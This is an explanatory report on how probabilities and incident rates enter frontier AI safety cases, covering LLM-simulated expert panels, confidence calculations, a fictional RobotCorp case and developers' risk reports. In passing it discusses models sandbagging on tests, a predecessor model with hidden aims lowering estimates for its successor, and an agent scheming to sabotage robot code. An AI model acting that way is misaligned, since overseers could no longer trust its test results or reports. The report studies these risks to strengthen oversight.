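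2. The estimating model analyses a benchmark task. It lists the skills the task requires, what else an AI that could solve it could probably do, and the simplest problems that would still defeat that AI.
3. The estimating model takes on one of the profiles, reads the attack scenario and the success rate without AI, and gives the lowest and highest plausible success rates with AI.
4. It weighs the arguments, chooses a figure and criticises it. For example, it checks whether the increase over the rate without AI makes sense both as a ratio and as a difference.
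5. It gives a final estimate, a range, its confidence that the range contains the true value, and a summary of its reasons.
6. A program repeats this for the other profiles and averages the five estimates.

The prompt asks for the average success rate over many attempts, with a range that expresses uncertainty about that average rather than variation between attempts. It also tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past, which could widen ranges that were already wide enough.

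A developer could adapt these steps to estimate its own incident rate, using the new model's test results in place of the benchmark task and the previous model's incident rate in place of the success rate without AI.

### A panel made up entirely of models

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) wanted a reproducible way to put probabilities on the lowest-level claims of a safety case, which support all the others. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play 50 experts in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. They set the randomness of its answers high to encourage varied views. The panel answered for up to five rounds, but stopped early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. The method gave the most weight to experts whose answers changed least between rounds, so it favoured stubborn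 experts as well as those with sound judgement.

The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent news. But its probabilities were also less extreme, and a cautious forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the events that happened from those that didn't.

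Barrett and colleagues then asked about eight doubts that could undermine a safety case on cyberattacks. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down and 66% for the concern that evaluators under pressure may bias their tests. The eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, received 19%. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of each estimate was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

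The researchers saw this consistency as an advantage, and it would let an auditor reproduce the figures, but the figures could still be consistently wrong. The similar answers to seven different doubts may reflect only a general sense that each was fairly likely. Some doubts were also vague. For example, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" doesn't specify how many attacks or for how long.

### People and models on the same scenario

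SaferAI's simulated experts ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Murray and colleagues compared them with the nine human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts answered only once, because a second round had not noticeably improved their estimates in early trials.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 50% lower, the total damage is only an eighth as large. In some cases, the human panel expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but a board that saw only the simulated estimates would have seen far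 more reassuring figures.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Unlike the humans' estimates of total risk, theirs did not develop heavier tails as the assumed AI ability increased, and their uncertainty stayed closer to the median.

The simulated experts' estimates of risk sometimes fell as the assumed AI became more capable. This should not happen, because the prompt said that an AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each task looked to the attack, or that their own ranking of the tasks was wrong. They also note that the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimates steadily. The smoother human estimates are therefore not necessarily more accurate.

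In two scenarios with no human panel, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI reduces the expected damage. Their stated reason was that unreliable AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down. But part of the reduction came from how they stated their uncertainty. Suppose the estimate without AI has a median of 100 attacks a year and a 90% interval from 10 to 1,000. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about 266. If a simulated expert's estimate with AI raises the median to 120 but narrows the interval to 60 to 240, the mean falls by about half, to 131. An analyst who sees a lower mean should check whether it comes from a lower central estimate or only from a shorter tail.

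### Tests against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz accept that nobody can observe most of the rates in a risk model, so they tested whether simulated experts could answer similar questions with known answers. They also tested whether relevant evidence improved the experts' estimates.

The known answers were the published success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. SaferAI had used two of them, Cybench and BountyBench. The third, CyberGym, has 1,507 software vulnerabilities. The researchers removed one result at a time, showed five simulated experts the rest, and asked them to estimate the missing one. The table compares the experts' average error, in percentage points, with the error from guessing the average of the other results.

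| Model or method | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| GLM-5 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Average of the other results | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well, and a developer could download them and run them on its own computers, without sending confidential test results to another company. But these two models came out after all three benchmarks and may have learned some of the answers in training. Memory doesn't explain most of the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. When the researchers asked them for the Cybench results without showing them any other results, the average error rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1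 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1.

The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers had not asked for a particular confidence level, so there is no exact rate the ranges should have achieved. But ranges that miss the true value more than half the time, as they did on the lowest-scoring benchmark, are little use for setting a safety margin.

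To test sensitivity to evidence, the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation with the true values fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Simple averaging would produce a negative correlation, because removing a high score lowers the average of the rest. Restoring the agents' names recovered most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark made little difference. The simulated experts were therefore relying heavily on what they knew about each AI model, and a new model has no public reputation to draw on before release.

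Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a well-known expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Adding a few years of newer measurements lowered GPT-5.1's median forecasts by 11% to 28%. This shows that the forecasts respond to new evidence, but not whether they moved by the right amount.

### What agreement with people is worth

In SaferAI's pilot on hacking puzzles, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Lorenz and Fritz found that GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from those of the group that expected more help from AI, and therefore at least 11.6 points from the other group's. SaferAI had found that its own simulated experts resembled the more conservative human experts, so a developer could find a model to support either view.

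Some agreement is also almost automatic, because people and models were given the same starting figure, a 25% success rate without AI. On the puzzle rated at 42 minutes, someone who repeated that figure would have been within three percentage points of everyone in the second human group. A better test is whether simulated experts come closer to the human estimates than the starting figures do. Even then, both may have learned from the same sources. If a widely read industry report overstates how many attacks succeed, human experts who have read it and models trained on it will make the same mistake.

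Different models can disagree greatly where the starting figures give less guidance. These are the median estimates for the ransomware scenario with the most capable AI considered, together with the product of the two medians:

| Source | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Total attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human panel | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
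| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 158,000 |

The two models' totals differ by a factor of 19. Their outputs contained similar reasons why the numbers could not rise further, such as law enforcement and a crowded market for ransomware, so a board could not tell from the reasons which total to believe.

Several profiles of one model are much less independent than several people. In the ransomware study, different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round, while the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. A difference twice as large means about four times the variance, so roughly 80% of the variation came from the choice of model. If the answers of n experts have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as reliable as that of

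n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, five profiles are worth about 1.2 independent experts, and fifty are worth hardly more. This is only a rough calculation, and it leaves out any mistakes that all the models share. After discussion, the difference between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. A narrow spread among profiles therefore greatly understates epistemic uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at first-round differences and at disagreement between models.

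Most of the simulated experts misread one question in the same way, and discussion made the problem worse for Opus 4.1. The experts had to estimate the average ransom, and their instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that those victims pay $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted the average among victims who pay, and the human panel answered accordingly. But the wording was ambiguous, and four of the five simulated experts on each model started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The one Opus 4.1 expert that had read the question as intended cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after the discussion showed that it was unusually high.

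The researchers found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. Opus 4.1's written reasons never mentioned it. After the researchers clarified the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. A developer could use simulated experts this way to find ambiguous questions before putting them to a human panel.

Barrett and colleagues suggest showing simulated estimates and reasons to human panels. To limit anchoring, the organisers should show these only after the humans have given their first private answers. They could also treat each model as a single expert, however many profiles it plays, and score it on seed questions more recent than its training data. A model can answer hundreds of these questions, so its calibration score would probably be more reliable than any human expert's.

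### When a model assesses its successor

A developer may want to use its own current model as the simulated expert because this would keep confidential test results inside the company. But a successor is usually more capable than any model the simulated expert has information about. In Lorenz and Fritz's CyberGym test, the largest errors came where the missing agent had outperformed every agent shown to the simulated experts.

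The two models may also have the same blind spots, because the company probably trained them on similar data with similar methods. If the old model doesn't recognise a certain kind of harmful advice as harmful, it may leave that advice out of its estimate for a successor that also gives such advice. The problem gets worse if the old model also grades the successor's tests. If it misses half of the failures and then accepts the recorded failure rate when estimating the incident rate, its estimate will be half what it should be, and asking it to check its own work may not reveal the error.

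Murray and colleagues warn that a model may also score below its real ability on tests, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because it underperformed deliberately (sandbagging). Either would lower every estimate that depends on those scores. The researchers expect the probability of such a failure to matter more than anything else in a risk model that includes it. An older model with hidden aims could also give a low estimate to help its successor get released. None of these studies found this, but the estimate alone could not rule it out.

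A company that wants to release its model can still bias the estimates from simulated experts, because it chooses the estimating model, the profiles and the wording. The low cost of each run also makes selective reporting easier. If an estimate has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the lowest of 20 runs will be about 9 points below the average. The company should therefore fix the prompts and the number of runs in advance, and give an outside reviewer every result.

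Outside reviewers can test whether a simulated expert favours its own developer by putting the same questions to models from other developers, or by changing the prompt so that the new model appears to come from a rival. If the estimated incident rate rises when only the company's name has changed, the simulated expert is biased, and the size of the increase gives a first measure of how strongly.

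## How safety cases use the probabilities

A developer has to turn estimates from its experts, whether people or language models, into a claim that its board can accept or reject. A claim such as "this model will cause fewer than one serious incident a year" contains a rate. The board also needs to know how confident the developer is that the claim is true, and the two numbers are easy to confuse.

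### The rate in a claim and the confidence in it

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day. One in 20 such predictions has been wrong in the past, so the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. That confidence comes from the forecaster's methods and record, and it is separate from the forecast, which could itself be a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain.

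A parameter distribution gives a confidence for every possible claim about the rate. Panel B's distribution, with a mean of 0.5 incidents a year and a long tail, gives these:

| Claim about the yearly incident rate | Panel B's confidence that it is true |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 52% |
| Below 0.5 | 74% |
| Below 1 | 85% |
| Below 2.4 | 95% |
| Below 5 | 99% |

All five rows describe the same opinion, so a developer can quote the first to advertise a low rate or the last to sound certain. The board should therefore fix either the rate or the confidence before it sees the distribution.

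Developers face the same trade-off when they choose what to argue for. They can claim, for example, that "the model poses no cyber risk", but have little confidence in it. Or they can make a weaker claim that is easier to support, that the probability of damage above a certain amount is no more than a certain percentage. Makers of car electronics or aircraft software can follow a standard that specifies how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide for itself when it has done enough.

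Panel B's 85% confidence in a rate below one also assumes that the panel received sound evidence. If reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the test results were seriously wrong, they can rely on the panel's figure only in the other 90% of cases, so their own confidence in the claim could be as low as 0.9 × 85%, or 76.5%. A safety case has many such assumptions, and doubt about each can lower the confidence reported to the board.

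### How confidence reaches the top claim

Barrett and colleagues calculated this reduction for part of a safety case on cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It arranges a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the claims that support it below, and evidence at the bottom. Each step has a side-claim that states why the step is valid. Reviewers check the logic of the whole tree before assigning any probabilities.

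The claim in the example is that if criminals use the model for a new kind of attack, the company will detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on three others:

1. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
2. The company updates its safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
3. The company takes the model offline within one day of finding that its main safety claim is false.

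For illustration, the researchers assumed that the evidence made these claims 60%, 90% and 80% probable. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%. The example also has four side-claims, each with some doubt attached, and multiplying by their probabilities reduces the result to 20%. This is the product method:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

where C is the claim, the S terms are the claims that support it, and W is the side-claim.

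The other method adds up doubts. The doubt about a claim is one minus its probability, and the doubt about the top claim can't exceed the total of all the doubts below it:

P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(W)) + (1 − P(S₁)) + … + (1 − P(Sₙ))]

In the example the doubts add up to more than 100%, so this method guarantees nothing and the confidence counts as zero.

To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim under either method, each of its seven parts would have to be about 99.3% probable. A complete safety case has many more parts. With 70 equally uncertain parts, the product method would require each to be about 99.93% probable. Few people could honestly be that confident about how quickly a company will respond to a new kind of attack.

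The product method assumes that the claims are independent. In the example they probably aren't, because the same staff and budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. If two claims are each 90% probable and independent, both hold with 81% probability. If they can only fail together, the figure is 90%, and if they never fail together, it is 80%. The sum of doubts gives 80%, which is a valid lower bound in all three cases. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but this lower bound doesn't require it.

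In both methods, adding a claim that is at all uncertain lowers the total, even if the claim only makes an unstated assumption explicit. A developer could therefore raise its calculated confidence by leaving claims out. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers adjust the result by hand to account for this, but such adjustments are a matter of opinion and make two safety cases hard to compare. More elaborate methods can represent dependence between claims, or evidence from two sources that support the same claim, but they require someone to supply more probabilities.

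### Doubts that need an answer

A reviewer may also find a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case, which Assurance 2.0 calls a "defeater". For example, a company may have tested its emergency procedure successfully, but a reviewer may have evidence that staff would not follow it in a real emergency. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it, up to the top, count as unsupported, even if confidence in them is 95%.

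The developer can resolve a defeater by showing that it is wrong or by changing the system or the argument. If neither is possible, it can record what remains as a residual doubt, estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, and ask someone to accept that risk. Barrett and colleagues advise starting with defeaters that are easy to investigate and likely to prove correct, so that developers find any fatal flaw early.

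Barrett and colleagues ran into difficulty when they tried this on the seven-day claim. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee new kinds of attack. If the monitoring is in doubt, Assurance 2.0 requires an estimate of the risk from attacks the monitoring would miss, which are the same attacks nobody can foresee. An expert panel would have no better information. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers put more effort into limiting the damage from any kind of attack.

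### RobotCorp's share of one in 10,000

RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, puts a probability inside the claim itself. It wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The researchers, who played the roles of safety engineers and managers, divided this limit among the possible causes:

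| Cause of harm | Limit on the probability | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 10,000 | Depends on the rows below |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Depends on the two rows below |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Proposed controls, with the evidence still to gather |

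Scheming here means the agent secretly pursues an aim RobotCorp doesn't share. The limits for mistakes and scheming add up to the limit for harm without malice. Limits can be added even if the causes aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But every possible harm must belong to one of the causes. The researchers assign harms with several causes to the dominant one, but had not yet tested this rule on mixed cases, such as a criminal who exploits an agent that is already scheming.

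The exposure is three months of use by one company, with one version of the model and one set of permissions. Any change to these requires new tests before the agent can add code to the product again. Harm counts if it occurs at any time in the life of a robot that contains the agent's code, so a death five years later would be included. The claim sets no limit on how much code the agent writes. If RobotCorp used the agent all year at the maximum risk the claim allows, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,500. If 10,000 similar companies did so, together they would cause about one unacceptable harm every three months.

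Very little supports the figures. The researchers list among their own open defeaters that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed the confidence in it. They also don't explain why mistakes and scheming should get equal shares. The limit for scheming has to cover harm through both the robots' software and the company's own systems. The researchers had not yet divided it between the two routes, but their claim about the software uses the entire 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the company's systems.

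RobotCorp could test its controls much more easily than it could test the overall probability of harm. Suppose the agent attempts sabotage once in the three months, code checks miss 1 in 200 such attempts, and the robot's physical limits fail to contain 1 in 200 harmful programs. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs in 1 in 40,000 deployments. By the rule of three, 600 planted tests of each control without a failure would support its 1 in 200 figure at 95% confidence. Supporting the 1 in 40,000 figure directly would take 120,000 deployments without harm.

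The benefit of combining the two controls depends entirely on their failing independently, and in this case any dependence would make the true risk higher. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single weakness defeats both controls, perhaps because the agent has found a movement that looks harmless in the code and stays within the robot's physical limits. The probability of harm then rises to about 41 in 40,000. The researchers identified a similar danger within the code checks, where the tools could all miss the same faults if the agent helped to write them.

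Confidence in the argument matters as much as the stated probability. Suppose RobotCorp argues that the risk of harm is 1 in 10,000. Reviewers are 95% confident that the argument is sound, but think the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were wrong. Their overall probability of harm is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so halving the 1 in 10,000 figure would barely reduce the total.

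The researchers eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering the evidence. An unfinished safety case can support this kind of decision because RobotCorp can stop the work at any time without having put anyone in danger.

### The same estimate under different rules

A board with a complete distribution still needs a rule for comparing it with a risk threshold. Suppose the threshold is one serious incident a year. Panel B's mean is 0.5, so the model passes if the board uses the mean. Panel B's 95th percentile is about 2.4, so the model fails if the board requires 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold. A board could also limit the chance of a bad year, for example by allowing at most a 1% chance of five or more incidents. Panel B puts that chance at 2%, so the model fails that rule as well.

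Comparing several panels shows what each rule leaves out. Panel A is certain that the rate is 0.5 incidents a year. Panel C is also certain that the average is 0.5, but expects incidents to come in clusters. A new panel, D, gives a 96% chance that the rate is 0.1 a year and a 4% chance that it is 100.

| Panel | Mean rate (limit 1) | 95th percentile of the rate (limit 1) | Chance of five or more incidents in a year (limit 1%) |
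|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, pass | 0.5, pass | 0.02%, pass |
| B | 0.5, pass | 2.4, fail | 2%, fail |
| C | 0.5, pass | 0.5, pass | 2%, fail |
| D | 4.1, fail | 0.1, pass | 4%, fail |

The mean suits decisions in which every incident does about the same harm and the harms add up. If a company releases many models and its errors differ from one model to the next, the total number of incidents over time will be close to the sum of its mean estimates. But panels A and B have the same mean, even though panel B's estimates imply a far higher chance of a bad year.

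A high percentile protects the board against an estimate that turns out too low. But it doesn't reflect how high the incident rate could be beyond that percentile, so panel D passes despite a 4% chance of a hundred incidents a year. The choice of percentile is also arbitrary. Panel B would pass at the 80th percentile, where its rate is about 0.7, and fail at the 90th, where it is about 1.5. And the rule rewards overconfidence, because experts can make a model pass by giving narrower ranges. Since experts' 90% ranges contain the truth much less than 90% of the time, a board that uses a percentile should first check how well calibrated the panel is.

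Panels B and C make identical forecasts, but only B fails on the percentile, because it attributes most of its uncertainty to ignorance instead of chance. The earthquake reviewers at the National Academies identified the same problem. A limit on the chance of a bad year avoids this problem, because that chance includes both kinds of uncertainty.

But the chance of a bad year depends on the upper tail of the distribution, where experts have the least evidence. The alternative curve for panel B, which has the same mean but a thinner tail, gives a 0.4% chance of five or more incidents and would pass. A board could reasonably require a model to pass on both the mean and the chance of a bad year under every curve the panel considers defensible. The percentile is more useful for deciding whether to gather more evidence, since it shows how high the rate could be.

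### When to pay for more evidence

More evidence is worth gathering only if some possible result would change the decision. Panel A is certain, so no test could change its mind. Panel B sees a 15% chance that the rate is above one incident a year, so a company that relies on panel B would want to find out whether it is.

A company can use the distribution to calculate the most that any test could be worth. Suppose a serious incident costs $50 million, including the harm to people outside the company, and a year of sales is worth $50 million before those costs. The company then breaks even at one incident a year. The mean of panel B's distribution is 0.5 incidents a year, so the expected gain from releasing the model now is $25 million. If the company could learn the true rate first, it would cancel the release whenever the rate was above one, and its expected gain would rise to about $35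 million. Knowing the true rate is therefore worth about $10 million, and a real test is worth less because it leaves some uncertainty.

Delay also costs money, so if the model will be obsolete in a year, even a perfect test would justify a delay of at most about three and a half months. Both figures depend on the assumed cost of an incident. If each incident cost $500 million and sales stayed the same, then under panel B's mean, releasing the model without further evidence would be a bad decision.

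Panel B's 95th percentile would fall below one after about eight and a half months of use at the planned level without incidents. The panel's own estimates imply an 80% chance of that happening. A single incident would raise the panel's mean to just over one, and the model would then fail on the mean as well. A trial with a tenth of the users would need seven years to provide the same evidence. For incidents this rare, a small early release would mainly reveal gross errors, so the developer has to rely on tests of the steps that lead to an incident, as RobotCorp would with its planted sabotage.

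Deciding now makes more sense if the company can reverse the decision. If it runs the model on its own service, notices incidents quickly and has committed to withdrawing the model after the second incident, a rate of five a year will do much less damage than panel B's forecast suggests. These measures don't help once anyone can download the model, or if incidents take six months to come to light. In those cases the company should demand stronger evidence before release, because it can't use most of what it learns afterwards.

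### What developers publish

Anthropic states its overall conclusions about risk in words. In a 2025 pilot report, it gave its view of the existing risk from its models' own misaligned behaviour, instead of arguing that the models were safe, and called that risk "very low, but not completely negligible". In a later report, it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

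In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change shows that Anthropic revises its rating when the evidence gets worse. But a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold, or whether Anthropic became less certain about it. Nor can a reader check the new rating against the incidents of the next six months, because "low" doesn't imply any particular number of them.

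Outside reviewers can still test the reasoning behind a verbal rating. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, in which the company rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating and found significant problems with the rigour of the analysis. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a gain in transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

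The August report also disclosed a failure that shows why an estimated rate should state which safeguards it assumes. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. If experts had estimated the risk assuming that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, but it was off for 2% of those requests, about 3% would get through instead of 1%. The actual effect could be smaller, because contractors may well make fewer dangerous requests than the public. Still, a panel asked only how well the filter works would have had no reason to consider whether it was on.

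OpenAI has come closer to publishing rates by using simulated deployments to forecast bad responses, but those forecasts would cover only one step in an estimate of serious incidents.

OpenAI's plans for safety cases currently concern training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

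Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's procedure for training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After a team writes its safety case, a colleague writes a dissent that looks for flaws and separately assesses the risk, and the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A similar dissent before release could include its own distribution over the incident rate. The board would see both distributions and could ask why they differ.

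The main claim in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 is instead that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming within Google. RobotCorp's team tried to reuse this safety case but found that it couldn't rely on the claim. The argument depended on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model, and reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. The team recommends that developers tell customers the conditions under which a safety claim holds and give them data on how the model fails, so that they can estimate an incident rate for their own use.

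None of these ratings and claims is an incident rate with a distribution around it, and the law doesn't require one, since even the European code allows estimates of probability in words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses "systemic" for both the systemic risks in the European rules and the catastrophic risks in the Californian statute. A shared term is convenient for a single internal process, but a company that put a rate on "systemic" incidents would have to choose one definition, because some deaths count under only one set of rules.

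### False precision

The main objection to putting numbers in a safety case is that they look more exact than they are. For example, the researchers got RobotCorp's 1 in 40,000 by twice halving a target that nobody had derived. A board member who sees the figure without its history may think somebody measured it. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who designed the method of calculating confidence, advise using its absolute figures with caution and mainly for less critical systems. They therefore trust the calculation least for catastrophic risks, where a board most wants a number.

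Defenders of numerical estimates reply that producing them is useful even if the estimates themselves are not. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence credibly, but concluded that trying to do so leads to better safety cases because it forces people to look for doubts. RobotCorp's figures support this, since adding them up shows that one of the two routes for scheming has no allowance, which nobody could have noticed if the researchers had called both risks "very low".

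This reply justifies calculating the numbers, but it is a weaker reason to base a decision on them. The exact figures matter little if a model passes with every distribution the experts could defend. If it passes with only some of them, the board has to make a judgement that the numbers can't settle, and this should be stated openly in the safety case.

The board also has to understand what the numbers depend on. Before approving a release, a director should be able to say what would happen to the incident rate if the filter failed twice as often. RobotCorp's researchers designed tests for this kind of understanding. In one, an expert changes a figure in the safety case, such as the reliability of the code checks, and the decision-maker has to predict which claims will weaken. In another, an expert plants an error for the decision-maker to find. The researchers have not yet tried these tests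 on anybody, but a developer could run them before a release meeting with little effort.

### Arguing towards a conclusion

A developer usually writes a safety case because it wants to release the model, and this motive may influence every estimate in the case. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that only provide a formal justification for a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to the cases AI developers write after finishing a model. Other critics fear that one persuasive document would allow testing to stop. Feakins and colleagues respond that safety engineers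 expect to keep reassessing a system until it goes out of use.

Barrett and colleagues accept that people who write safety cases will be biased, and compare them to defence lawyers. A court doesn't expect a defence lawyer to be neutral, because a prosecutor argues the other side. Barrett and colleagues propose several rounds of criticism, first within the team, then from colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally from outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer attributed the discovery partly to not starting from a strong belief that the system was safe.

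The comparison with a court works only if the prosecution has enough time and access. A developer's safety team may spend months on a case that an outside reviewer has two weeks to read, and the developer decides which test results the reviewer sees. METR's criticism of the "very low" rating shows that outsiders can find serious weaknesses, though METR had access to some non-public material. But a critical review doesn't stop a release unless someone has the power to act on it. The vetoes in OpenAI's training guidelines give that power to senior leaders, who also have an interest in the company's success.

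Choosing the decision rule late gives a developer another way to reach the answer it wants. After seeing panel B's distribution, a company can justify releasing the model by using the mean, while a rival that wants the release blocked can insist on the 95th percentile. Each could defend its choice in good faith. Before the experts give their answers, the company should therefore publish its threshold, the exposure the threshold applies to, and the rule for comparing an estimate with the threshold. If it later changes any of these, it should also report the result under the original versions.
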